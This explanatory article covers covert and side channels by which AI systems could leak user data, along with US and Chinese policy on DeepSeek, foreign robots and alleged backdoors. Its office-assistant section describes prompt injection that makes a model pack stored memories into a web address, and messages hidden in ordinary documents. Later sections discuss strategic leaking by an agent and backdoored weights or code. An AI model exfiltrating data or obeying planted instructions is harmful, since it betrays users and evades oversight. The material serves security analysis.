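# Hidden Surveillance Channels in Deployed AI Systems

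## What it takes for an AI system to spy

A hidden surveillance channel is a path by which an AI system passes information about its users or their surroundings to someone its operators never meant to inform. The subject covers chatbots, assistants that listen to meetings and read files, and robots with cameras and microphones. It is part of computer security, where exfiltration means sending information out of a system without authorisation. Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from work in the 1970s and 1980s on large computers shared by many customers.

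### The parts of a deployed system

An AI system is built around a file of learned numbers called weights. The weights do nothing on their own; a separate program loads them into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, and runs those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. This produces a score for every possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Sound and images are also converted into numbers and then processed in much the same way.

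An AI model runs on a host computer with its own operating system, disk and network connection, and it matters a good deal who owns that computer. Someone who types into a chatbot on its maker's website has already sent the maker the text before the model begins any calculation. A firm that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) on its own server sends the maker nothing, at least by that route.

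Many systems also have tools. An agent is an AI model that can take actions through software tools as well as answer in text. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to open a file or fetch a web page. The surrounding software recognises the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. The last part is the sensors: microphones, cameras and position trackers. Other software switches them on and off, and their recordings may or may not reach the model.

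A model's weights only compute outputs, and another component must act on those outputs to start a recording or open a network connection. So a leak needs three things: incoming information, a way out, and someone who can receive and interpret what leaves. If any one is missing, the leak fails. A model that secretly copies passwords would leak none on a machine that holds no passwords. A camera robot with no radio or port can fill its memory with pictures of a house, but they stay there until someone removes the memory. The recipient therefore need not be present during the recording and could collect the data a month later.

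### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave the standard formulation of the difficulty of blocking every route by which a program could leak data. A customer runs a program owned by someone else, called the service, and must give it confidential data to work on. Confinement means preventing the service from passing that data to anyone but the customer. Lampson pointed out that a leak is harder for the customer to notice than a malfunction, because a malfunction produces wrong answers while a leak generally leaves no sign.

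He listed seven ways to leak data and sorted them into three kinds of channel. Five of the seven use storage. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write to a file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner reads in time, or send the owner's program a message. The fifth storage method requires only permission to *read* a file that the owner can write. On many systems, a program that opens a file locks others out of it, so a locked file can stand for 1 and an unlocked file for 0. Given enough time, the service can send any data this way with three files. One carries the bit, a second signals that a bit is ready, and a third signals that the receiver has read it.

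Lampson's next kind is the legitimate channel, such as the bill for using a service. The service's owner must see a copy, so the service can encode data in the amount. Strict rules about the form of bills cut this to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting to zero takes more drastic measures. The last kind is the covert channel, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, a service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can observe the changes in speed. The signal is noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable code will still get the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

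Later writers use "covert channel" more loosely and include a message hidden in the amount of a customer's bill, since nobody meant the amount to carry the customer's data. This wider sense is the useful one for AI systems because their main legitimate output is text. In this sense, a covert channel is a way of deliberately sending information through something that was not meant to carry it.

Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would prevent leaks, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical" because even a request to the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed letting the confined program call only programs that are trusted or themselves confined, and letting the customer determine everything that goes into the remaining channels. For instance, the customer would work out the bill, and the owner could accept or refuse it. To control signals sent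 through the program's speed, the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate unnecessary disk activity. Where that used too many resources, he suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Covert channels and side channels

A covert channel has a willing sender, while a side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect from which an observer can work out what a system is doing. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, a history of processor flaws, notes that writers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, and gives an early example of a side channel. In 1956 Peter Wright of the British security service MI5 bugged a telephone next to a cipher machine in the Egyptian Embassy in London. Each morning the clerk entered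 the day's settings, and the recorded clicks revealed enough about them for the British to break the cipher. This was a side channel because neither the clerk nor the machine's builder was using the clicks to send anything. If someone had rigged the machine to click in code, the same sounds would have been a covert channel.

A sender who cooperates can exploit a physical effect more efficiently than a victim who merely happens to produce it. The capacity of a covert channel is therefore an upper limit on that of the corresponding side channel, as *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) states, so closing the covert channel also closes the side channel.

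A covert channel implies that someone or something arranged to send information, whereas a leak can be unintentional. If an eavesdropper can guess the topic of a conversation from the timing of encrypted network traffic, that is a real leak, but it isn't evidence that the model or its maker meant to inform anyone.

### How much a slow channel can carry

Channel capacity is the maximum rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information. A channel with a capacity of 1 bit per second can carry 86,400 bits in a day, or 10,800 bytes, which is a few pages of plain text. It can send a 256-bit encryption key, the secret number that unlocks whatever its owner has encrypted with it, in 256 seconds. An hour of speech compressed to 8,000 bits per second is 28.8 million bits, which would take about 333 days to send.

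| What leaves | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 256 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| A page of text (3,000 bytes) | 24,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| An hour of compressed speech | 28,800,000 | about 333 days | 80 hours |

The two speeds in the table come from the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for trusted computers. The section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes channels above 100 bits per second as "high", because many terminals then ran at about that rate, and accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. The channel that can leak an encryption key in just over four minutes is right at that lower limit.

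Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, explained what goes wrong. Capacity is a long-run average. In their formula it is the largest achievable value of

(H(X) − H(X|Y)) / E(T)

where H(X) is the information the sender puts in, H(X|Y) is what the receiver still does not know after noise has done its work, and E(T) is the average time per symbol. Now imagine a noiseless channel on which the first bit takes 1 second, the next 2, the next 4, and so on, doubling each time. Over the long run its capacity is zero. It will nonetheless deliver a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 seconds. They proposed that designers also ask how long the dangerous message is, how accurately it must arrive and how quickly.

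The formula also shows the defender's two options, adding noise or adding delay, and both have drawbacks. Moskowitz and Kang analyzed a database in which an update succeeds only if every user's program votes for it, so a malicious program can signal a bit by voting yes or no. Random "no" votes would make the signal less reliable. But if each of 15 programs votes no at random 10% of the time, an honest update needs nearly five attempts on average (1/0.9^15), and at 30% it needs about 211.

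An AI system can reduce these transmission times by shortening the message before sending it. An hour of talk is roughly 9,000 words, or about 54,000 bytes as plain text. A channel that carries 1 bit per second can send that text in five days, compared with 333 days for the audio. A 100-character summary takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes.

### An office assistant and its ways out

Suppose a firm installs an AI assistant on a computer in its meeting room. The assistant has a microphone, access to the firm's shared files and an internet connection. It transcribes meetings, drafts the follow-up mail and looks things up. Its possible leaks are these:

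- If the model runs on its maker's servers, every recording or transcript goes there in the normal course of business. The maker may store it, or train a later model on it.
- The application or the operating system sends telemetry, data about its own state and surroundings that a device sends to its maker or operator. A crash report can contain a piece of whatever was in memory.
- A software library or an update opens a connection of its own, and the model plays no part.
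- The model writes a confidential detail into a search query, a calendar entry or some other tool request, and an outside company receives it.
- The assistant mails or shows an answer to a colleague or client who has no right to the contents.
- An attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This is prompt injection. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes planted text that could make a model pack stored memories of its user into a web address, from which a remote attacker collects them.
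- Notes that the assistant kept from one meeting turn up in a conversation with somebody else.
- Log files, which often include the model's written reasoning, sit where administrators or an outside monitoring firm can read them.
- Where several agents share the work, they pass each other more than the task requires.
- The wording or layout of an innocent document hides a message, as the amount on Lampson's bill could.
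- An eavesdropper draws conclusions from the size and timing of encrypted traffic, or a deliberate sender varies them.
- The computer's speaker, lights, heat or radio emissions carry data to a receiver nearby, at a speed that depends on the hardware and the distance.
- An intruder takes over the computer and reads the microphone and the files directly.

Lampson doubted that such lists could be complete, and this one may not be. Some entries are easy to narrow, for example by egress filtering, which blocks all outgoing network traffic except to approved destinations. But filtering doesn't prevent an approved destination from receiving more data than it should.

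Ordinary channels such as tool requests and logs probably carry the most leaked data. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several cooperating agents, gave each model 100 scenarios involving secrets and checked what the agents sent to outside tools, wrote in their logs and told the user. Agents forwarded sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. In more than 65% of scenarios, a secret escaped through tool requests or logs but did not appear in the answer shown to the user. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed most of the leaks. These figures count secrets that reached an outside interface or a log, whether or not anyone misused them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, also identifies risk at every step of an agent's work and criticizes the benchmarks it reviewed for each testing only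 one kind of data path.

### Who receives it, and whether any of this is new

Lampson had one recipient in mind, the service's owner, but the office assistant raises three possibilities. The maker could receive data openly through its servers and telemetry, or secretly through a backdoor, a hidden behaviour or means of access that only those who know of it can use. An outsider could hijack the assistant by prompt injection, break into its computer or overhear it. Or the system could send information that nobody requested, because training gave it a tendency or goal its developers did not intend. This last possibility does not fit the requirement of a recipient well, because the information might go to another AI system, a stranger, or no one in particular.

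A sceptic could fairly say that all of this describes an ordinary untrustworthy program with a microphone. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, argues that covert channels are irrelevant on systems where users decide who may see their files. A malicious program acting for a user on such a system can give the data away through ordinary requests, and the operating system cannot tell whether the user wanted that. The program therefore has no need for covert channels such as file locks. Most office assistants work under these conditions, with their user's permissions and an open connection, so covert channels hardly matter until someone restricts the ordinary ways of sending data out.

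*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) accepts the old theory but argues that AI agents are a new kind of sender. A conventional program does not treat a person's credit score as more valuable than any other part of the record. A capable AI agent could work out which fact would do the most harm and use a tiny channel to send only that. If the receiver can guess which question the signal answers, a single bit may be enough to reveal, for example, whether someone has a particular diagnosis. Limiting leakage therefore limits harm only if the sender does not choose strategically, the two parties lack the shared background to settle on the damaging fact, or the channel is too small to carry even that fact.

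The argument is theoretical and assumes a sender with some reason to leak. It also understates what older spyware could do. Programmers could always write spyware that searched for passwords, but they could not write instructions for a conversation nobody had foreseen. A language model can pick out the one damaging sentence in a meeting on any subject, and it needs the same ability to write the meeting summaries the firm bought it for.

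## The case that foreign AI reports to its maker

Governments that restrict foreign AI products are usually concerned about the maker, and this concern applies even if the product has no covert channel. The maker of a hosted chatbot already receives its users' questions and documents, and a robot may upload camera images so that remote software can help it navigate. The maker's government can then order the company to hand over the data.

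### How a prompt could reach a foreign state

When a civil servant pastes a draft contract into a Chinese chatbot for a summary, encryption protects the text from eavesdroppers in transit but not from the maker, whose software must decrypt it before the model can process it. The maker also has the account details, the network address and the times of use, so it can link the contract to a person and to everything else that person has asked. One draft contract may reveal little, but a year of questions from several hundred people in the same ministry could reveal what the ministry is negotiating, which suppliers it prefers, and which of its staff have debts or illnesses.

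Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. Article 10 lets them work abroad as well as at home, and under Article 28 anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution. The duty of secrecy matters most to a foreign customer, because a company that complied could not tell its users. The absence of any known case is therefore weak evidence that no agency has asked.

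The law does not require companies to hand over data unasked or to give the agencies a permanent connection to their servers. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations, and a defender of the law could also read "in accordance with the law" in Article 7 as a restriction. But the law does not define "support", and its remedy for an agency that oversteps is a complaint to a higher authority, which is little use to a foreigner who doesn't know that anything has happened. The law gives Beijing the means to compel a maker, but that does not establish whether Beijing has ever made an AI company hand over foreign users' prompts.

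The charge is hard to settle by inspection because software updates can change what a product does. A laboratory that takes a robot apart in March can examine only the software installed at the time. In June the maker can release an update that uploads more pictures or leaves the microphone on, and most owners will install it because the same updates fix security flaws. The maker can change a model on its own servers even more easily, since the customer installs nothing. Buyers therefore have to trust the maker and its government for as long as they use the product.

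### The orders against DeepSeek

The US government has applied this reasoning most fully to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that releases open-weight models and also offers an app that runs on its own servers. The app became the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025, and federal and state officials reacted within weeks. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) compared their concerns with those behind the federal purchasing rule against Huawei's telecom equipment. The US Commerce Department and the Navy banned DeepSeek from government devices, as did New York, Tennessee and Virginia, according to Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026). South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025.

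Congress included two bans in the annual defence authorisation act it passed in December 2025. The ban for intelligence agencies, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards requiring those agencies and their contractors to remove "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems. The standards must include exceptions for national security and research, and rules for reducing the risk where an exception applies. The section covers the app and the service but does not mention model weights that an agency has downloaded and runs itself.

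Section 1532 of the same act is broader. According to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, it gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Secretary may grant waivers case by case. The prohibition also covers AI systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

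On 24 July 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 for civilian agencies, which his department published in the Federal Register on 20 October. He acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on the recommendation of an inter-agency council that reviews risks in government purchases. Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products from agency systems. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) points out that this can include software from a vendor with no other tie to DeepSeek.

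Mullin's grounds follow the argument closely:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the legal system gives the authorities extensive access to private companies' infrastructure.
- Creating an account gives the company personal information, and it may also "fingerprint" users, which means recognising them by the combined details of their devices.
- Prompts from government employees or contractors could carry sensitive data to China.
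- That data, alone or combined with public information, could produce usable intelligence on Americans or on government programmes.
- The models themselves may contain malware or other security weaknesses, and outside researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* observed that some of these concerns are specific to China, while others would apply just as well to an American chatbot. Every hosted chatbot receives its users' prompts, and most services collect account details. The case against DeepSeek in particular therefore depends on where its servers are and which law applies to the company.

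Neither of those grounds applies to every system the order covers. If a software firm in Ohio builds a contract-checking tool on DeepSeek's weights and runs it on American servers, the tool need not send anything to Hangzhou. The relevant concern for that tool is that the model itself might contain something harmful, which is a question for experiments on whether weights can hide a backdoor. There is still a practical case for the order's wide wording, because a department that buys a finished product often cannot tell whether the vendor runs the weights itself or forwards requests to DeepSeek, and the vendor could switch after the sale.

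The wording also creates obligations for private firms, although The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not ban businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek for their own purposes. Contractors whose civilian contracts contain the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek-based products or used them on the job. They have three business days to report anything they find, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

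Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception, which requires a "compelling justification" such as harm to a critical function. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, though Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the notice does not explain how the days are counted. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, decides on the requests. Until removal is complete, Homeland Security encourages agencies to monitor incoming and outgoing traffic, keep fuller logs and tighten controls on exfiltration. The secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

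The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders for those systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that neither parallel order gives reasons, so outsiders can examine the case only for the civilian order.

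DeepSeek did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment, but the Chinese foreign ministry did, Chan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology and trade, and promised to protect the rights of Chinese companies.

### Foreign-made robots and cars

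A robot can collect more than a chatbot because it doesn't rely on anyone typing. It films and maps the rooms it moves through, and its cameras capture people who never agreed to its terms of service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) notice *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (DA 26-786, 28 July 2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the FCC's Covered List. New models on the list cannot get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. The law required the FCC to add them because an inter-agency body convened by the White House had sent it a finding of unacceptable risk the day before.

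The inter-agency body argued that "malign actors" could use data collected by robots to watch Americans or strengthen foreign intelligence services, and that someone could take control of the robots remotely. Its evidence included a remote actor gaining access to thousands of household robots, which illustrates the danger from outsiders more than from makers. In the same notice, the officials accused makers more directly over power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. They said foreign firms could switch the inverters off or use them to collect and exfiltrate data.

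Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* sets out the definition. A machine counts as an advanced robotic device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is a mobile machine that can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any ground or docking station.
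- It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
- It has a wired or wireless network component with a speed of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction.
- Software on the robot or elsewhere controls its autonomous navigation, its perception, its data collection or its remote command. Firmware and AI model weights count as software.

At 200 kilobits per second, a robot could upload an hour of compressed speech in under two and a half minutes. Any home robot with ordinary Wi-Fi will exceed that speed.

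The definition leaves out road vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and robots fixed in one place, such as factory arms. Drones have had their own entry on the Covered List since December 2025. "Foreign-produced" means that the robot fails the test for a domestic product in the government's purchasing rules. To pass, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65% of its component costs, rising to 75% in 2029. The ban therefore treats a German warehouse robot the same as a Chinese one. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot that passes the test stays off the list even if engineers in another country designed it. So although the definition mentions weights, the ban depends on where the hardware comes from.

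Owners may keep their robots, and shops may keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorised before the listing. The restriction also does not affect federal purchases or use, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet. Foreign producers have until 1 January 2028 to apply to the Department of War for a Conditional Approval, which takes a robot off the list. They must disclose their owners and directors, any foreign government influence, a detailed parts list, the origin of the robot's software and who is responsible for updates. They must also submit a timetable for manufacturing in the United States.

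Listed equipment cannot normally be changed after authorisation, so without an exemption a robot already on sale could not have received even a security patch. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to American consumers until at least 1 January 2029. A maker could add surveillance through the same update system it uses for repairs. Blocking updates would close that route but leave known faults open to intruders.

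Cars raised the same worry earlier, since a modern car has cameras, microphones, a position tracker and a mobile connection. The US Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule bans covered software linked to China or Russia from model year 2027, and similarly linked connectivity hardware from model year 2030. Sidley notes that the FCC's definition of a robot borrows from this rule but drops the nationality test and the phase-in. The car rule is closer to the argument that governments can compel makers, because it depends on which government has power over the supplier.

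Congress may return to the nationality test for robots. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) points to a provision in the House's next defence bill, H.R. 8800, that targets humanoid robots from foreign adversaries.

### What the House committees recommended

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen proposed extending the treatment of DeepSeek to Chinese AI in general. Andrew Garbarino leads the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar the Select Committee on China. Their report followed a seven-month investigation and contains 12 recommendations, which the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak described. They would have the government:

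- ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from federal contract work
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them
- set standards for identifying where a model came from, and create an "AI bill of materials" listing the models and components inside a product
- give CISA the job of coordinating reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and set up an independent board to investigate the serious ones
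- support American open-weight models as an alternative.

The bill of materials would fill a gap in the DeepSeek order, since a contractor cannot report a component it doesn't know it has. The support for American models responds to the committees' finding that US companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they perform well at a much lower price. The committees found no American open-weight models that matched them on both performance and price. Airbnb told the investigators that it used Alibaba models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, had built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, and DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models.

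The investigators had company documents, written answers and classified briefings, but did not establish that these companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or an unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information. The chairmen based their case on future risk, warning that more capable models could acquire functions that conventional security evaluations might miss. Congress has not enacted the recommendations.

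The report also contains a separate accusation that is easy to confuse with spying. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. The companies allegedly posed as customers to collect answers from American companies' models. Even if the accusation is entirely true, it is not evidence that a Chinese chatbot reports on its users.

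### The same charge from Beijing

Chinese officials can make the same argument about American AI. American AI companies receive their users' prompts, and American law can compel them to produce data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider served with a valid warrant or order must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In 2008 Congress also authorised intelligence agencies to require American communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages without a separate warrant for each target. American companies can contest such orders in court, and some have. This is a real difference from the Chinese system, but it might not reassure a Chinese official whose staff use an American chatbot.

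In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, warned about relay services for foreign AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in mainland China, so some users there go through a relay, which forwards their requests and returns the answers. The relay's operator can read and store every prompt before the foreign maker receives it, and a user who has checked the maker's privacy policy may know nothing about the operator.

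A month later China's industry ministry claimed that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, contained a backdoor. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, where it can open files and execute commands, and it sends the material it is working on to Anthropic's servers for the model to process. Because this is part of the normal service, a Chinese company that considers its code sensitive has reason to be careful even without a backdoor. A backdoor is a more serious charge, and to support it an investigator would need to show that the suspect function was more than an ordinary fault or a known part of the service.

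On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls from US lawmakers for advanced chips to include location tracking. A bill then before Congress would have required exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location, so that officials could detect smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued publicly against building in remote "kill switches" because hackers could exploit them. These proposals gave Chinese officials some reason to worry about future chips, but they were not evidence that the H20 already had a tracking function.

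## The case that the spying charge outruns the evidence

Sceptics of the spying charge object that officials have extended a reasonable worry about hosted services to models that send nothing to their makers. Few of them defend DeepSeek's app. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, distinguishes the apps, which send user data through servers in China, from Chinese open-weight models, which most users run on their own computers.

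### Why a downloaded model sends its maker nothing

The argument has four steps:

1. An open-weight model is a file of numbers from which a separate program computes an answer.
2. To send anything over a network, a program must ask the operating system to open a connection. Multiplying numbers does not make that request.
3. The programs that could make the request are the one that loads the model, the chat window and any tools. The user chose these programs, and none of them sends data to the model's maker.
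4. The maker therefore receives nothing that the user types.

The first two steps describe how computers work, and hardly anyone disputes them. The third is an assumption about the surrounding software and tools, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

The House committees that investigated Chinese models have moved towards accepting the argument. In April 2026 John Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies "could turn over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Airbnb then told the investigators that it ran its Alibaba models on servers in the United States, so Alibaba would not receive customer calls that the National Intelligence Law could require it to hand over. By November the committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly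 to China, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported. Airbnb and DoorDash also said that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

By this reasoning, a Chinese model on a firm's own server can be more private than an American chatbot. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that even major American companies choose Chinese models because they can run them themselves instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University told Tech Policy Press that American commercial models also take in their users' data, and that the companies don't explain how they use it.

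### What the argument takes for granted

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) quotes the list of precautions DoorDash gave the committees. The company treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It checks model files against cryptographic hashes, permits only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails. These precautions correspond to ways the third step could fail.

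Some older model file formats can hold program code as well as numbers, and the code runs when someone loads the file. That code could open a connection before the model answers any questions. Secure formats hold only the numbers and their labels. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and comparing it with the published one shows whether anyone altered the file on its way to the user. The hashes would also match if the maker had put something harmful in the original file.

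The argument is much weaker for an agent with a browser than for a document summariser. If an agent can fetch web pages, the model could write a customer's details into a web address, and even software with no spying code of its own would send the request. The software must therefore also stop the model from sending data the user wouldn't want to send. A summariser that only returns text to a screen doesn't give the model this route.

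The code a model writes could also leak data. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that, because the training data is secret, no one can conclusively rule out backdoors in that code, even when the weights are open. A programmer might install backdoored code on another machine, where it could open a connection weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Insecure code could help an intruder, but it does not by itself send data to anyone. Experiments are needed to test whether a maker can train a model to leak data on purpose.

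Many users also never download the weights. The argument doesn't apply to a business that sends its requests to DeepSeek's own servers. Airbnb rents its servers from an American provider, so it has to trust that provider, but not Alibaba, with its customers' data.

### The missing case

No published case appears to show a model, rather than an app or a device, passing users' data to its maker's government. The best-documented transfers involve DeepSeek's app. In 2025 a German data protection authority found that the app unlawfully sent German users' data to servers in China, according to the Atlantic Council. Under its own policy, DeepSeek stores user data there. The House Select Committee on China called the website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", Tech Policy Press reported, but neither the German finding nor the company's policy shows that an intelligence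 agency read the data.

A more recent incident involved a model but not this kind of leak. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to the joint report published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). Because the attacker was an outsider, a bank could have been a victim without ever installing Chinese AI.

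The House investigation did not establish a breach or disclosure at Airbnb, Anysphere or DoorDash. That is useful evidence for the sceptics, but weaker than seven months of investigation might suggest. The inquiry focused on where the models came from, how their makers trained them and how companies acquired them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release announcing the results. Company documents and briefings would probably not reveal a concealed leak. Finding one would have required recording the systems' network traffic over a long period and explaining every connection. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know of something they cannot publish, but the public cannot assess it.

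Uren, who writes a security newsletter for the legal website Lawfare, called the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks to firms. He replied that the committees' warning about problems evaluations may miss presumably applies to any AI system, and that organisations should plan for such problems wherever the system was made.

Officials can answer that spies try not to leave proof. How far this answer goes depends on how likely outsiders would have been to catch the spying. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that a product spies for its maker's government, and let *d* be the probability that outsiders would have exposed it by now if it did. Assuming nobody would wrongly expose an innocent product, Bayes' rule gives the probability of spying after no exposure as

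0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9)

The belief falls only to about 9.1% if *d* is 10%, but to about 1.1% if *d* is 90%. These figures are invented, but the first case resembles a hosted chatbot, whose maker could copy prompts for the state inside its own network, where no customer can look. The second resembles a downloaded model, which would have to send data out through the customer's network, where the customer can record it. Many firms also run the same files.

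The officials' answer is strong for apps and weaker for model weights run on a well-monitored server, though less so if the model could wait for a rare trigger or hide its message in ordinary traffic. But a lack of proof can never make spying more likely than it seemed before. Otherwise, it would also be evidence that every American chatbot spies.

### Security or trade policy

China's foreign ministry responded to the DeepSeek ban by accusing Washington of politicising trade and technology. The American rules on robots support that complaint more than the DeepSeek order does. The Federal Communications Commission's listing does not apply to federal agencies or to models already authorised, even though a government office would be one of the worst places for a robot that sent data to Beijing, and a model authorised last year has the same cameras as a new one. The listing also covers robots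 from allied countries, and producers seeking an exemption must submit a timetable for manufacturing in America, which has little to do with where a robot sends its pictures.

Some of these objections have reasonable replies. Agencies buy equipment under separate rules, and the government can restrict those purchases by other means, as it did with DeepSeek. Barring new models keeps the number of risky machines from growing without taking robots away from current owners. Officials can defend the worldwide scope by pointing to the danger of hijacking, since an intruder may not care where a robot was made, but that argument applies to robots built in the United States too.

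Commercial motives are easier to find in the policy on models. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) judged that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms on it. Uren said the aim was to protect investment in American frontier models. The committees devoted much of their November report to prices, market share and the lack of a competitive American alternative. Beijing has commercial interests in these models too. Chan reported that it proposed in October to restrict exports of certain advanced AI models.

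American companies disagree about restricting Chinese AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir backed a letter on 24 July urging Washington to preserve access to models that anyone can download and run independently. They repeated the local-weights argument that such models give users more control over their data. Nearly 200 startups also opposed broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. These companies also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run the models and startups want cheap models. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and favoured controls based on a model's capabilities and the risk of misuse. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and could gain customers from a ban.

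A commercial motive does not make a security concern false. The committees would add that dependence on a rival's technology is itself a danger, and they may be right. But a country can depend on a foreign model that never leaks data, so evidence of dependence does not support the charge of spying.

### Why companies use the models anyway

Airbnb uses one version of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Airbnb told the committees that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility" because it could retrain them on its own data and adjust their behaviour.

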